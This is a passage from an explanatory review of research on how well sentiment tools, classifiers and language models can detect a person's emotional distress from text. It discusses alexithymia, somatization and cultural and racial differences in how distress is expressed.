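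Private messages might be more candid than Facebook posts. *Sochiatrist* (Massachi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) collected two weeks of messages from 25 students at Brown University. Three times a day, the students rated how well 20 words such as "upset", "scared" and "proud" described them at that moment, giving separate scores from 10 to 50 for positive and negative emotion. Three reviewers then read the messages around 110 of these surveys and agreed on an estimate of each score, taking about four minutes per case. Their estimates correlated with the students' scores at 0.30 for positive and 0.29 for negative emotion. When all three felt confident, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.38, so they had some sense of when the messages were informative. VADER, the better of two word-based programs, came close to the reviewers on negative emotion and did better on these private messages than earlier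 studies had found for public posts.

These figures probably overstate how well a tool would work live. The reviewers saw all the messages from 12 hours before the survey to 12 hours after it, because they had asked for more context in a trial run with two hours on either side. The programs also did best with the full day of messages. A clinic checking how a student felt at six o'clock would not yet have the messages from the next 12 hours. The researchers left out surveys with no messages close in time, so the figures don't cover periods when students weren't texting. Since each student contributed only four to six of the 110 cases, the correlations mix differences between students with changes within each student.

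Unlike a word counter, a language model can use context. Džubur and Pejović (2025), in *Inferring a Mobile User's Valence and Arousal through On-Screen Text Analysis*, tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, in a two-week study of 12 people's phone use. After five minutes of continuous use, an app asked participants to rate how pleasant and how energetic they felt, each from -3 to 3. The model estimated both ratings from the text on the screen during those five minutes. They compared its estimates with a baseline that always guesses the person's own average.

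For seven of the ten people with enough data, neither way of prompting the model predicted pleasantness with a smaller error than guessing the average. Across all ten, the typical error was 1.10 points for the average and 1.22 for the better prompt. The sentiment of the screen text had a correlation of 0.14 with pleasantness and almost no correlation with energy.

This result is little evidence of what a stronger model could do with a person's own messages. The app skipped messaging apps by default, so the text was mostly content from Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and similar sources that people had read, not written. The baseline is still worth copying, because a tool that cannot beat a person's own average gives no information about when she feels better or worse, even if it can distinguish her well from other people.

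### One person compared with another

For some purposes, researchers only need to know which people are more distressed than others. They then need just an average text score and one questionnaire for each person.

*Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* (Seabrook, Kern and colleagues, 2018) compared the emotion words in status updates from 29 Facebook users and 49 Twitter users with their scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. The average share of negative words had no reliable link with depression on either platform (0.12 on Facebook and -0.14 on Twitter), and neither did the share of positive words.

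The researchers also measured *instability*, the size of the jumps from one post to the next. Six posts with 0, 0, 0, 6, 6 and 6 percent negative words have the same average and overall spread as six posts with 0, 6, 0, 6, 0 and 6 percent, but the average squared jump is 7.2 in the first series and 36 in the second. On Facebook, people whose use of negative words was more unstable were more depressed, with a correlation of 0.44. On Twitter, instability had no reliable link with depression, and people whose use of negative words varied more overall were less depressed, with a correlation of about -0.35.

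Seabrook and colleagues suggest that Facebook posts may mirror swings in mood, while a wide range of emotion on Twitter may be a healthy response to politics and world events. Both ideas are plausible, but the samples are too small to support them. The researchers tested six word measures on each of the two platforms. If none of the 12 had a real link with depression and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46 percent chance that at least one looked significant. On Facebook, depression correlated most strongly with the time between posts, which was shorter for more depressed users (-0.61). As with the students' talkativeness, how often people spoke up was more informative than the emotion words they used, but on Facebook, posting more often went with feeling worse.

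The relationship is clearer in therapy sessions. Faust and colleagues found that client sentiment correlated with symptom distress at -0.34, while therapist sentiment correlated at only -0.04. They took the near-zero figure for therapists as a sign that the topic was not driving the result.

The two speakers' scores also correlate with each other, at 0.50, so they share about a quarter of their variation. Something common to both, such as the subject or the general tone of the hour, must produce it. A *partial correlation* estimates what remains between client sentiment and symptom distress once the therapist's sentiment is held fixed:

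(-0.34 − 0.50 × (-0.04)) / √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.04²)) = -0.37.

The link gets slightly stronger, which supports Faust and colleagues' reading. It also shows that a good part of the change in a client's score is unrelated to her distress, the weakness that premise 2 rules out.

Client sentiment correlated at only -0.19 with the OQ-45's measure of problems at work and in other roles, and at -0.20 with its measure of relationship problems, so it followed symptoms more closely than either of these. The questionnaire's scoring system also sorts clients into four alert levels, from functioning normally to being at risk of a bad outcome. Average sentiment differed between the levels by more than chance would explain, but the levels account for only about 5 percent of the variation in sentiment. Under one of the two methods for assigning alerts, clients at the second-worst level had the lowest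 average sentiment.

Two features of the clinic make the -0.34 hard to apply elsewhere. First, the correlation pools all sessions, and each client contributed between 2 and 32. Faust and colleagues got -0.32 for clients with five or fewer sessions, so a few long-term clients did not produce the result. But this calculation still mixes differences between clients with changes within each client, and sentiment could move in the wrong direction for each client over time, as in the invented clinic. Second, the therapists had to review each client's questionnaire before the session and were trained in how to discuss the answers. Clients who reported a bad week were probably more likely to be asked about it, and talk about a bad week sounds negative. The correlation might be weaker where nobody sees the questionnaire.

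The strongest results come from studies that ask people to write about how they are. Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024), in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, turned the nine items of the PHQ-9 into open questions and removed negative phrases such as "feeling down". Two groups, of 179 and 288 people, wrote answers about their past two weeks, which took under ten minutes on average, and completed the ordinary PHQ-9. Human raters, LIWC and ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model) then scored the tone of the answers. The correlations with current depression were:

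| Who scored the text | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | -0.66 | -0.58 |
| ChatGPT | -0.68 | -0.59 |
| LIWC | -0.52 | -0.47 |

ChatGPT's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.96 in both groups. The word counter also did far better than it had on everyday speech. Comparing LIWC and similar programs across studies, as in the table below, suggests why. The three middle rows come from earlier work that Massachi and colleagues summarize. Paired figures are for positive and negative emotion, except in the last row, where they are for Hur and colleagues' two groups. The table omits plus and minus signs.

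| What people said or wrote | Self-report | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|
| A week of everyday conversation | Average emotion that week | No reliable link |
| Facebook and Twitter posts | Emotion in general | 0.13 at most |
| Diary entries on a good and a bad event each day for 21 days | Average of nightly ratings | 0.21 and 0.22 |
| A three-minute talk, with gentle encouragement to talk about oneself | Emotion questionnaire | 0.29 and 0.24 |
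| Answers to nine questions about the past two weeks | PHQ-9 | 0.52 and 0.47 |

The correlation rises as the text comes closer to answering the question "How have you been?" The comparison is rough because the questionnaires and samples differ, and in the last row the text and the questionnaire cover the same nine symptoms. Still, the pattern is consistent with topic and audience usually affecting what people write more than feeling does. Hur and colleagues fixed the topic, and their participants wrote for researchers, with no manager or sister to reassure. Premise 2 therefore seems to hold best when someone has asked the writer how she is. A request for a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is much more like the text in the top row.

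### Change over several weeks

Hur and colleagues also asked whether the text could predict who would get worse. Participants completed the PHQ-9 again three weeks later. Because current depression strongly predicts later depression (the two scores correlated at 0.78 in the first group and 0.84 in the second), the researchers tested whether the tone of the writing improved the prediction beyond a person's first score, age, gender and education.

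When people or ChatGPT judged the tone, participants who had written more negatively tended to have more symptoms three weeks later than others with the same initial symptom score. This was true in both groups. LIWC scores did not improve the prediction in either group. The researchers tried to get better results from LIWC by dropping short answers, joining each person's answers into one longer text and counting specific emotions. Words for anxiety and anger predicted change in the first group but not in the second.

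The gain was modest. Human ratings accounted for about 5 percent of the variation that the other predictors had left unexplained in the first group, and about 2 percent in the second. The researchers also predicted each person's change using a model fitted to everyone else. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.43 in the first group and 0.17 in the second, and the average error was a little over two points on the 27-point scale. A clinic that is short of time could use these predictions to decide which patients to contact first, but not to tell an individual patient that she is about to get worse.

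Hur and colleagues suspect that the gain arises because the writing reflects a slow-moving tendency that precedes a change in symptoms. In the second group, participants wrote a day after filling in the questionnaire and the prediction still worked, so it did not depend on how they felt on one particular day. The researchers also estimated current mood from happiness ratings during a decision-making game. Tone correlated with mood at only 0.40 and 0.25, well below its correlation with two weeks of symptoms, and mood did not predict who would get worse.

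The other explanation is measurement error in the first questionnaire. Suppose a woman answers it carelessly and scores 10 when careful answers would have given 13. Her writing reads like that of someone who scores 13, and three weeks later she answers carefully and scores 13. Her text appears to have predicted a three-point rise in distress, though her distress had not changed. Any second measure of the same state would improve the prediction, because it corrects some of the error in the first measure.

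Text may still be useful as a supplement to a questionnaire. Watson, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items Using the Information-Determined Scoring (IDS) Framework*, tested this with 693 high-school students in Shaanxi, China. The students answered a depression scale, wrote an essay and completed 12 unfinished sentences. A language model scored every text for depression under four different prompts, and for each text the researchers kept the prompt whose scores added most to the 19 questions retained from the scale. Among students whose data were not used to choose the prompts, the text scores together were equivalent to up to 6.3 extra questions. In a simulated test that adapted to each student, scores were highly precise for 46.3 percent of students after ten items, compared with 35.5 percent without the text.

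Watson and colleagues selected the text scores by how well they fitted the questionnaire's own scale, so their method is unlikely to keep a score that picks up distress the students did not report. It measures distress more precisely in students who report it openly, but helps much less with students who hide it on the form.

### A newspaper's readers from day to day

The highest correlations come from averages over many people. For 20 days in November 2020, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* asked visitors to its website about their mood. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, compared the 268,128 answers with 452,013 posts from the newspaper's discussion forum, which they scored with both LIWC and a neural classifier trained on German text. The daily share of respondents who reported a good mood correlated at 0.93 with the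 average sentiment of that day's posts. Day-to-day changes in the posts' sentiment accounted for 70 percent of the variation in day-to-day changes in the survey.

The researchers then preregistered a second test, repeating the comparison with more than half a million tweets by Austrian users. The correlation was 0.63. It rose to 0.90 when they paired each day's survey with the next day's tweets. They suggest that news reaches the wider Twitter audience later than it reaches the newspaper's readers. They noticed the lag only after seeing the data, so 0.63 is the safer figure.

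The comparison has only 20 daily data points, all from Austria's second wave of COVID-19, when the same news was affecting nearly everyone, so the result might be weaker in a quieter month. But the survey was open to readers who never post, and text scores from the forum followed their mood too. Averaging over thousands of writers a day largely cancels out individual habits such as sarcasm or always saying "fine".

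On the forum, positive scores tracked self-reported mood more closely than negative scores did. The positive scores of LIWC and the classifier correlated with good mood at 0.81 and 0.89. The classifier's negative score correlated at -0.57, and LIWC's negative words had essentially no correlation (0.03). Pellert and colleagues think that Austrians may complain and swear in dialect, which the German dictionary does not cover. On Twitter, with the one-day shift, LIWC's negative words tracked mood much better (-0.74). Anyone tracking distress in a population would need to check the negative scores separately for each platform, because a combined score can correlate well with mood even when its negative half contributes nothing.

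With a correlation of 0.93, a newspaper could report that its readers as a group felt worse on Tuesday than on Monday, but not which readers felt worse.

### Conversations with chatbots

Detectors face a further difficulty in chatbot conversations because the chatbot influences what people write. Phang and colleagues compared their ChatGPT classifiers with self-reports in two ways. The first compared classifier results with answers to a short survey for about 400 people who chatted mostly in English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for loneliness, vulnerability and similar themes in a larger share of their conversations, and more often sought support or expressed affection. This is some evidence that the classifiers pick up a real difference between users. But someone can consider ChatGPT a friend without being distressed, or be distressed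 and use it only for work.

The second comparison comes from the controlled trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days and completed questionnaires about their well-being. Participants who reported more loneliness before the trial tended to show more emotional cues in their conversations. Phang and colleagues present this as a trend across groups of participants, so it is hard to compare with the correlations from therapy or social media. Loneliness is at least closer to distress than friendship with a chatbot is. Participants also rated how they felt after each day's chat, and a within-person test of such classifiers would need this kind of data.

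The trial also tested the influence of topic more directly than the studies of ordinary text could. Phang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to personal conversations (with prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory"), practical conversations (such as learning to budget), or conversations with no set topic. Participants given personal prompts triggered the classifiers more often than either of the other groups. Random assignment should have made the groups similar in how they felt at the start, so most of this difference probably comes from the prompts.

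Most people rarely trigger the classifiers unprompted. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, while a small number triggered them in more than half. Repeated flags may therefore be evidence of how a user feels, but an absence of flags is very weak evidence, since it is the normal result for contented and miserable people alike.

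A small trial shows how much a text score and a mood report can differ. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that teaches skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle with strong emotions. The researchers randomly assigned 45 university students to this chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot with the same course materials, or the materials alone, and 42 finished the 30 days. Students picked an emoji for their mood before and after each session. For the two chatbot groups, a neural classifier also scored each student's first and last message in a session. The researchers put both measures on a scale from 0 to 10.

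| Average change within a session | Therapy-skills chatbot | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the student's messages | 4.28 | 1.59 |
| Student's own mood rating | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The two groups differed statistically significantly in sentiment (p = 0.02) but not in mood (p = 0.23). They also showed no difference on longer questionnaires about mindfulness and managing emotions.

The classifier rated the messages much as people did. Two people rated 68 messages without knowing which chatbot each came from, and the classifier agreed with their average about as well as they agreed with each other (0.82 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). It also usually agreed with them on whether a student's messages had become more positive or more negative. Ye and colleagues therefore describe the score as a measure of the language, not of the student's emotional state.

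The design of the therapy-skills chatbot is a likely explanation. The chatbot asks about the student's situation, sets up a practice scenario, guides the student in applying a skill and gives feedback. The first message in a session is therefore likely to describe a problem, and the last may well be an answer to an exercise. A student can describe a quarrel with a roommate, write a calm practice reply, and still be as upset as before.

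The mood result also has weaknesses. The two chatbot groups had only 13 and 14 students, so the trial would miss a medium-sized difference about three times in four. The mood ratings did lean in the same direction as the text. The five-emoji mood scale was coarse, and the median student's average change was zero in every group. A larger trial might find that the therapy-skills chatbot improves mood a little more, but in this one the students' text scores shifted seven times as much as their mood ratings.

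## People who cannot identify or name their feelings

Ruth knows that she dreads work and could tell her sister so, but some people in her position don't recognize the feeling or can't find words for it. Psychologists call this trait *alexithymia*, from Greek words meaning "no words for feeling". It combines difficulty identifying one's feelings, difficulty describing them, and a habit of attending to outside events rather than one's inner state. *Using Digital Phenotypes to Identify Individuals With Alexithymia in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Meaney, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) adopts a model in which a person has to notice an emotional response and work out what it is before she can describe it. In this model, alexithymia interferes with the first two steps, so the third fails too.

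Unlike people who mask distress they recognize, people with alexithymia may have no clear sense of what they feel. Alexithymia also doesn't mean having weak emotions. In several experiments that Meaney and colleagues summarize, people with alexithymia had the same or weaker bodily reactions to unpleasant material (in heart rate, for example) than other participants but said they felt worse.

A small vocabulary is hard to separate from alexithymia. In a 2013 study by Wotschack and Klann-Delius, people who scored high on alexithymia used fewer and less varied emotion words but had no general vocabulary deficit. But Lee, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Furthering the language hypothesis of alexithymia*, pooled four studies of people with and without language impairments, and the impaired groups scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on alexithymia. Poor language skills may therefore be one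 cause of alexithymia, though many people with the trait speak and read well.

### Asking people about a failure of self-knowledge

The usual test is the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire with 20 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Depression May Not Be Related to Impaired Interoceptive Sensibility* gives examples, including "I am often confused about what emotion I am feeling". Totals run from 20 to 100. Researchers usually treat 61 or more as alexithymia and 51 to 60 as possible alexithymia. Someone who chose the middle answer every time would score 60, one point below the cutoff for alexithymia.

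To fill in the alexithymia questionnaire, people who are poor at observing their feelings have to judge how poor they are at it. The questionnaire still has some value, because people can notice that they are confused, and relatives may have complained for years that they never say how they feel. *Investigating alexithymia in autism* (Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia, 2019) also cites an experiment that compared how aroused people said they were with how much their skin conductance changed, and scores on alexithymia questionnaires correlated well with this measure. But someone who is sure that he feels fine would disagree with a statement that he is confused about his feelings. The questionnaire probably identifies people who know they have trouble with feelings and misses some of those with the most trouble. A structured interview exists, but 26 of the 29 studies that Lee and colleagues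 reviewed used a version of the questionnaire.

### How common alexithymia is

Around 10 percent of the general population have high levels of alexithymia, according to *Exploring Candidate Gene Studies and Alexithymia*. It gives ranges of 9 to 17 percent for men and 5 to 10 percent for women. These figures depend on the cutoff used, because there are no agreed diagnostic criteria.

The trait is much more common in some groups. Kinnaird and colleagues combined studies that used the Toronto scale and found that about 50 percent of autistic participants scored above the cutoff, compared with 5 percent of non-autistic participants. *Alexithymia in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* reports rates of 66 to 87 percent among patients with functional gut disorders, in which symptoms persist without visible disease, and about 30 to 35 percent among patients with inflammatory bowel disease. These rates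 may be high partly because people who don't recognize the bodily signs of emotion are more likely to see a doctor about them, thinking they are physical symptoms.

Alexithymia is also correlated with depression. *The effect of alexithymia on depression* (Liu, He and Hou, 2025) pooled 35 studies with 23,085 participants and found a correlation of 0.455. Depression correlated more strongly with difficulty identifying feelings (0.41) than with difficulty describing them (0.33). The overall correlation was somewhat higher in Eastern samples (0.50) than in Western ones (0.42), where norms about voicing emotion differ. Most of the studies used questionnaires for both traits, and people in a bleak mood may agree with any bleak statement, so the true correlation could be weaker. Even so, alexithymia will be far more common among people using a depression screening service than in a survey of the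 public.

The correlation also shows that people with alexithymia report more distress, on average, than other people. Most of them do not report that all is well, but how accurately they report their distress is a harder question.

### How people high in alexithymia write and speak

People with more alexithymia tend to use only slightly fewer emotion words. Lee and colleagues combined 13 studies in which people spoke or wrote about something emotional, and found a correlation of -0.16 between alexithymia and the use of emotional language. Without one outlying study, the correlation was -0.12, which corresponds to about 1 percent of the variation.

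Counting positive and negative words separately showed that people high in alexithymia used fewer positive words (-0.15) but more negative ones (0.21). A word counter would therefore tend to rate them as more distressed than others, often correctly, because alexithymia is associated with depression. Lee and colleagues suspect that a bias towards negative emotion, common in depression and post-traumatic stress, explains the pattern.

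Individual studies disagree. *Eliciting Expressions of Emotion* describes an experiment by Roedema and Simons in which people with high alexithymia scores used fewer emotion words when responding to emotional pictures, and another by Stone and Nielson that found no difference with open-ended questions. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Text messaging offers unique expressive avenue for those with alexithymia* (2023), participants texted one word or emoji to describe their current mood, and those high in alexithymia were no less expressive than the rest.

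*An Overview of Referential Process Linguistic Measures in the Italian Language* discusses interview transcripts in which people with higher alexithymia used less language about bodily sensations, at least on a dictionary-based measure. This suggests that they don't talk about their bodies in place of their feelings.

These studies probably understate the problem for detectors. Few participants had severe alexithymia. The average Toronto score across the samples was 50, and in one study of 54 people only six scored above 61. Researchers also nearly always asked participants to talk about emotion, and text scores track feelings best when people are asked about them. The studies show little about what the same people write to a chatbot when nobody asks how they feel.

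Sikström, Nicolai and colleagues (2024), in *Language or rating scales based classifications of emotions*, tested whether readers could identify a writer's feeling from a text. They asked 116 American adults to write about five sentences on a recent time of depression, anxiety, satisfaction or harmony, without using that word. Another 232 people each read one text and chose five words for the writer's emotional state. A program then used those words to classify which of the four states the writer had meant to describe. It was right 68 percent of the time for writers in the lower half of the group for alexithymia and 55 percent for those in the upper half. Chance accuracy would be 25 percent.

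The readers' own alexithymia made no reliable difference, so the information seems to be lost in the writing. Most detectors learn from readers' impressions, and more training on such labels cannot recover information that the text lacks. However, the difference between writers with high and low alexithymia was only just statistically significant, and most of the "high" half had ordinary scores. The task was also easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers told the writers which state to describe, so the writers did not have to identify their feelings first.

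### Language models and depression with alexithymia

*No Words for Emotions*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Bebezova, Paterson and Kredlow, describes a planned test of the sentiment software LIWC and VADER on personal memories written by people with and without alexithymia. It gives no results.

*Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* (Lam, Xian and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of 299 Cantonese-speaking adults in Hong Kong, 194 of whom had a history of major depression. A psychiatrist interviewed each of them with the Hamilton scale, a standard set of questions about symptoms, and a score of 8 or more counted as current depression. Participants also filled in a seven-item depression questionnaire. The researchers then trained eight language models, mostly variants of BERT, to predict the psychiatrist's result from the interview transcript.

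They compared methods by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The results cover the 214 participants who had completed the Toronto scale:

| | No alexithymia (108 people) | Possible alexithymia (56) | Alexithymia (50) |
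|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the questionnaire | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| AUC of the eight language models | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| Depressed according to the interview | 17 | 23 | 35 |
| Depressed according to the questionnaire | 12 | 25 | 39 |

Among people with alexithymia, the questionnaire found slightly more depression than the psychiatrist did, so they were not underreporting it. The questionnaire failed because it identified the wrong people as depressed. Its AUC of 0.35 suggests that the depressed participants tended to score lower than the others. However, only 15 people in this group were not depressed, and a standard approximation puts the plausible range for the AUC at roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the questionnaire may have been uninformative.

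The language models' success is less impressive than it looks because they worked from transcripts of the psychiatrist's interview. These included patients' answers to the questions that determined the Hamilton score, such as those about sleep, appetite and tiredness. A model could do well by learning how psychiatrists score such answers, without having to detect depression in what patients volunteered. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tests on free speech. The results still suggest that people with alexithymia can give informative answers to concrete questions.

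Meaney and colleagues used software to detect alexithymia itself, which could warn a clinic to interpret a patient's distress scores with extra care. They recorded 96 Australian veterans with probable post-traumatic stress disorder as each described a traumatic event for one minute, and trained a program on features of their faces, voices and words. The average AUC was 0.87, but it fell to 0.55 in one of the five rounds of testing. The program's F1 score was 0.78, slightly below the 0.80 it would have scored by labelling every veteran alexithymic, since 64 of the 96 were. Its ranking of patients may be useful, but its yes-or-no labels were no better than giving everyone the same label. The researchers also treated the Toronto scale as the right answer, so a program that matched it perfectly would have repeated the scale's mistakes.

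### A man with headaches

Suppose a man named Martin writes to a chatbot: "Headache again, third this week. Awake at four most nights. Snapped at two people at work." His message contains no emotion words.

A word counter would probably score the message 0 percent for both positive and negative emotion, unless its dictionary includes "headache" or "snapped". A classifier trained on film reviews would probably label it Negative because it is a string of complaints, but it would do the same for complaints about a hotel. A language model given the instructions from Phang and colleagues' ChatGPT study should label Martin as not seeking emotional support, but would probably label him as sharing personal problems. A current model asked whether the message could come from a distressed person would very likely detect the combination of poor sleep and short temper and answer that it could.

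That last answer is the best of them, but the message could equally come from a man with migraines or a new baby. A clinician would want to rule out physical causes and would ask when the headaches started and what else changed around that time. Martin might only say "fine" if she asked how he feels about work, so she would ask what happened just before he snapped, what goes through his mind at four in the morning, whether the headaches ease on holiday, and what his wife has noticed. She would also ask directly about thoughts of suicide. If she learns that he lies awake going over a coming round of layoffs, she has information that no score of the original message could contain.

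A questionnaire might also miss Martin's distress. On the PHQ-9, he could report poor sleep nearly every day (3 points) and tiredness on more than half the days (2), and answer "not at all" to every other item, including feeling down. His total of 5 would be the lowest score in the mild range, and the form has no item for headaches or irritability. The detector and the questionnaire would both indicate that little is wrong, and a researcher comparing them would count this as a success for the detector.

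When a questionnaire and a detector miss the same people, the detector looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a clinic tests a detector on 100 people, 30 of whom are distressed. Twenty of the 30 report their distress on a questionnaire, and the detector flags 16 of them. The other ten cannot identify their feelings, and both the questionnaire and the detector miss them. Measured against the questionnaire, the detector's sensitivity is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, but its true sensitivity is 16 out of 30, or 53 percent. If it also wrongly flags 7 of the 70 people who are not distressed, its true specificity is 90 percent, but the measured figure is 91 percent because the clinic counts the ten missed people as not distressed.

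Nobody knows how many people are like Martin. People who score high on alexithymia usually report plenty of distress. In Meaney and colleagues' study, for example, veterans with and without alexithymia had almost the same depression scores. But a man who believes he is fine would probably also score low on the Toronto scale, so studies that rely on it would place him in the comparison group. To find him, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on his naming a feeling, such as a clinician's interview, his wife's account, or later sick leave. All of these are less direct than a good self-report, and none would be enough by itself to establish what he feels.

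### Whether distress can be felt and not recognized

A sceptic may object that if Martin sincerely denies being distressed, even to himself, then perhaps there is no felt distress to find. The psychologist Michael Argyle took a similar view of happiness in a textbook that *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* quotes: "If people say they are happy then they are happy."

If the objection is that people can't feel what they have no words for, it is too strong, because a baby with an earache feels pain without being able to say or think that it does. Martin can at least report that his head hurts and that he lies awake, both of which are unpleasant, but he can't describe his state in emotional terms. Some psychologists hold that people start with vague unpleasant states and learn, partly through language, to sort them into anger, sadness or fear. If they are right, Martin may feel bad without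 there being any fact about whether he feels sad. A detector would then be correct to report no sadness but wrong to report no distress.

The harder version of the objection is that an unpleasant feeling must at least be apparent to the person who has it. *The experience and meta-awareness of pleasure* distinguishes having an experience from being aware of having it, with the example of a reader whose mind wanders. He is conscious of his daydream throughout, but may not realize for a page that he has stopped following the book. Martin could likewise feel worried at night without noticing it, while his attention is on the clock and the ceiling.

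Some philosophers go further and argue that people in general can misjudge their own feelings. Dan Haybron, as quoted in *Introspective Insecurity*, holds that "even the gross qualitative character of our conscious experience can elude our introspective capacities", so people can be wrong about whether their days are pleasant, not only about the details. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often misjudge even the experience they are having now. In one of his examples, his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He examines himself honestly and finds no anger, but concludes that she was right because she reads his face better than he can introspect.

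The example is persuasive about anger but less so about *felt* anger, because a face can show irritation that the person does not feel. Haybron's own theory in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (2022) allows for this, since it treats happiness as consisting largely of dispositions, such as a tendency towards a relaxed or cheerful mood. By the same reasoning, Martin's readiness to snap would be part of his emotional condition even when he feels nothing in particular. A clinic has good reason to care about that condition, but a detector that picked it up would be measuring something other than felt distress.

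Martin recognizing the feeling, with help if necessary, would count as evidence of it. Asked the right questions, he might say that his stomach turns every Sunday evening, and then that he supposes he is scared of losing his job. Or he might say two years later that he was miserable that winter and hadn't known it. Neither would be proof, since a clinician's questions can suggest a feeling and memory can make a past winter seem worse than it was. But if no question, change of job or later reflection would ever lead him to recognize anything unpleasant beyond the headaches and lost sleep, the sceptic has a point. Calling his state felt distress would add nothing to saying that he sleeps badly and has a short temper.

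## Norms about showing distress: culture, language and gender

Unlike Martin, who has no name for what is wrong with him, many people know how they feel but have learned when to keep it to themselves. *Display norms* are shared expectations about which feelings to show, to whom and how strongly. Ruth's colleagues may expect her to say she is fine, while her sister would be hurt by the same answer.

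Norms about showing distress can distort a detector's score in three ways. People may express less distress than they feel, as when a soldier writes home after a terrible month and mentions only the food. They may describe it in terms the detector doesn't associate with distress, such as headaches. Or they may use common words to mean something milder or more severe than usual, as when one family calls a late train "awful" and another uses the word only for funerals.

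Each distortion needs a different remedy. Nothing can recover words the soldier never wrote, but a detector can learn unfamiliar terms from examples and adjust for "awful" if it knows how the family talks. All three break premise 3, that the same wording goes with the same feeling whoever is writing.

### Distress described through the body

In the best-known example, a 1993 survey of 19,223 people in China, only 16 reported ever having had a mood disorder, a rate several hundred times lower than in North America. Ryder, Yang and Heine review the explanations in *Somatization vs. Psychologization of Emotional Distress*. The most common is *somatization*, which means presenting psychological distress mainly as physical symptoms.

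In 1980 Chinese doctors often diagnosed neurasthenia (*shenjing shuairuo*, or "weakness of nerves"), a condition that includes fatigue, poor sleep and a tight or swollen feeling in the head. That year the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman interviewed 100 patients with this diagnosis at a hospital in Hunan province and concluded that 87 had depression by American criteria. Ninety of the 100 complained of headaches and 78 of insomnia, but only 9 gave depressed mood as a chief complaint. A program that searched their chief complaints for sadness would have missed most of the patients with depression.

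Neurasthenia was an *idiom of distress* for these patients, a way of talking about suffering that others in a community understand. Ryder, Yang and Heine give another example, the *ataque de nervios* ("attack of nerves") in Hispanic cultures, which can include a feeling of rising heat. A clinician who doesn't know this will find the fear harder to recognize, especially with a standard interview that has no question about heat. A dictionary of fear words that omits "heat" has the same gap.

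Kleinman had no Western patients for comparison. In a 2008 study, the psychologist Andrew Ryder and colleagues compared 175 outpatients in Changsha, the capital of Hunan, with 107 Canadian outpatients of European descent in Toronto. They asked about symptoms in three ways:

| How the researchers asked | Bodily symptoms | Psychological symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Open question about why the patient had come | Chinese patients reported more | Canadian patients reported more |
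| Structured interview about each symptom | Chinese patients reported more | Canadian patients reported more |
| Written questionnaire | No reliable difference | Canadian patients reported more |

The difference in bodily symptoms on the open question was much smaller after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences between the groups. The two groups also had about the same difficulty identifying and describing their feelings, so a message like Martin's, which mentions headaches and sleepless nights, may come from someone who knows she is depressed.

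Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond "somatization" and "psychologization"*, compared the same patients symptom by symptom. When the interviewer simply asked what had brought them in, 56 percent of the Chinese patients and 48.6 percent of the Canadians mentioned depressed mood, a difference that could easily be chance. The Canadians were more likely to mention hopelessness (8.4 against 1.1 percent). In the structured interview, they also reported some bodily symptoms more often, including weight gain (15.9 against 1.7 percent) and sleeping too much (17.8 against 5.7 percent). The assumption that Chinese patients talk about their bodies and Western patients about their feelings would therefore be a poor rule for a detector.

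The Changsha patients attended the hospital where Kleinman had worked two decades earlier, and doctors there had since largely stopped diagnosing neurasthenia. The rise in depressed mood from 9 to 56 percent exaggerates the change, because Kleinman studied only patients diagnosed with neurasthenia. Still, Dere and colleagues believe that the accepted ways of presenting distress changed markedly within a generation. A detector that once worked well for a population can go out of date as these norms change.

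The study has two main limits. The Toronto patients came to a depression clinic, mostly through doctors whom the clinic had asked to check that depression was the main problem, while most Changsha patients referred themselves to a clinic for "neurosis". Everyone in both groups had already sought psychiatric help, so the study may have missed people who take their headaches to a general practitioner and might never mention low mood.

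Norms also depend on who is listening. Dere and colleagues describe a study by Simon and colleagues of 1,146 patients in 14 countries. When researchers asked about both bodily and psychological symptoms, the balance between them was similar across countries. But patients varied in which symptoms they emphasized when seeking care, and those at walk-in clinics, who had no regular doctor, were more likely to present bodily ones. The same person might therefore describe her distress differently to a chatbot she has just opened than to a therapist she has seen for a year.

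### Words that mark depression in one group only

Many text measures of depression count the word "I". People with more severe depression tend to use it more, and psychologists often read this as a sign of self-focus. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pattern holds for Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 participants, with equal numbers of Black and White people matched on age and gender, who shared their Facebook status updates and filled in the PHQ-9.

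The use of "I", "me" and "my" rose with the severity of depression among White participants but not among Black participants. Black participants used these words more overall, and their use varied about as much as that of White participants. A detector that counted "I" would have rated Black participants as more depressed on average but would not have helped identify which of them were depressed.

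Rai and colleagues also used software to sort the posts into themes. Across all participants, 23 negative themes became more common as depression increased. Five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, did so only among White participants.

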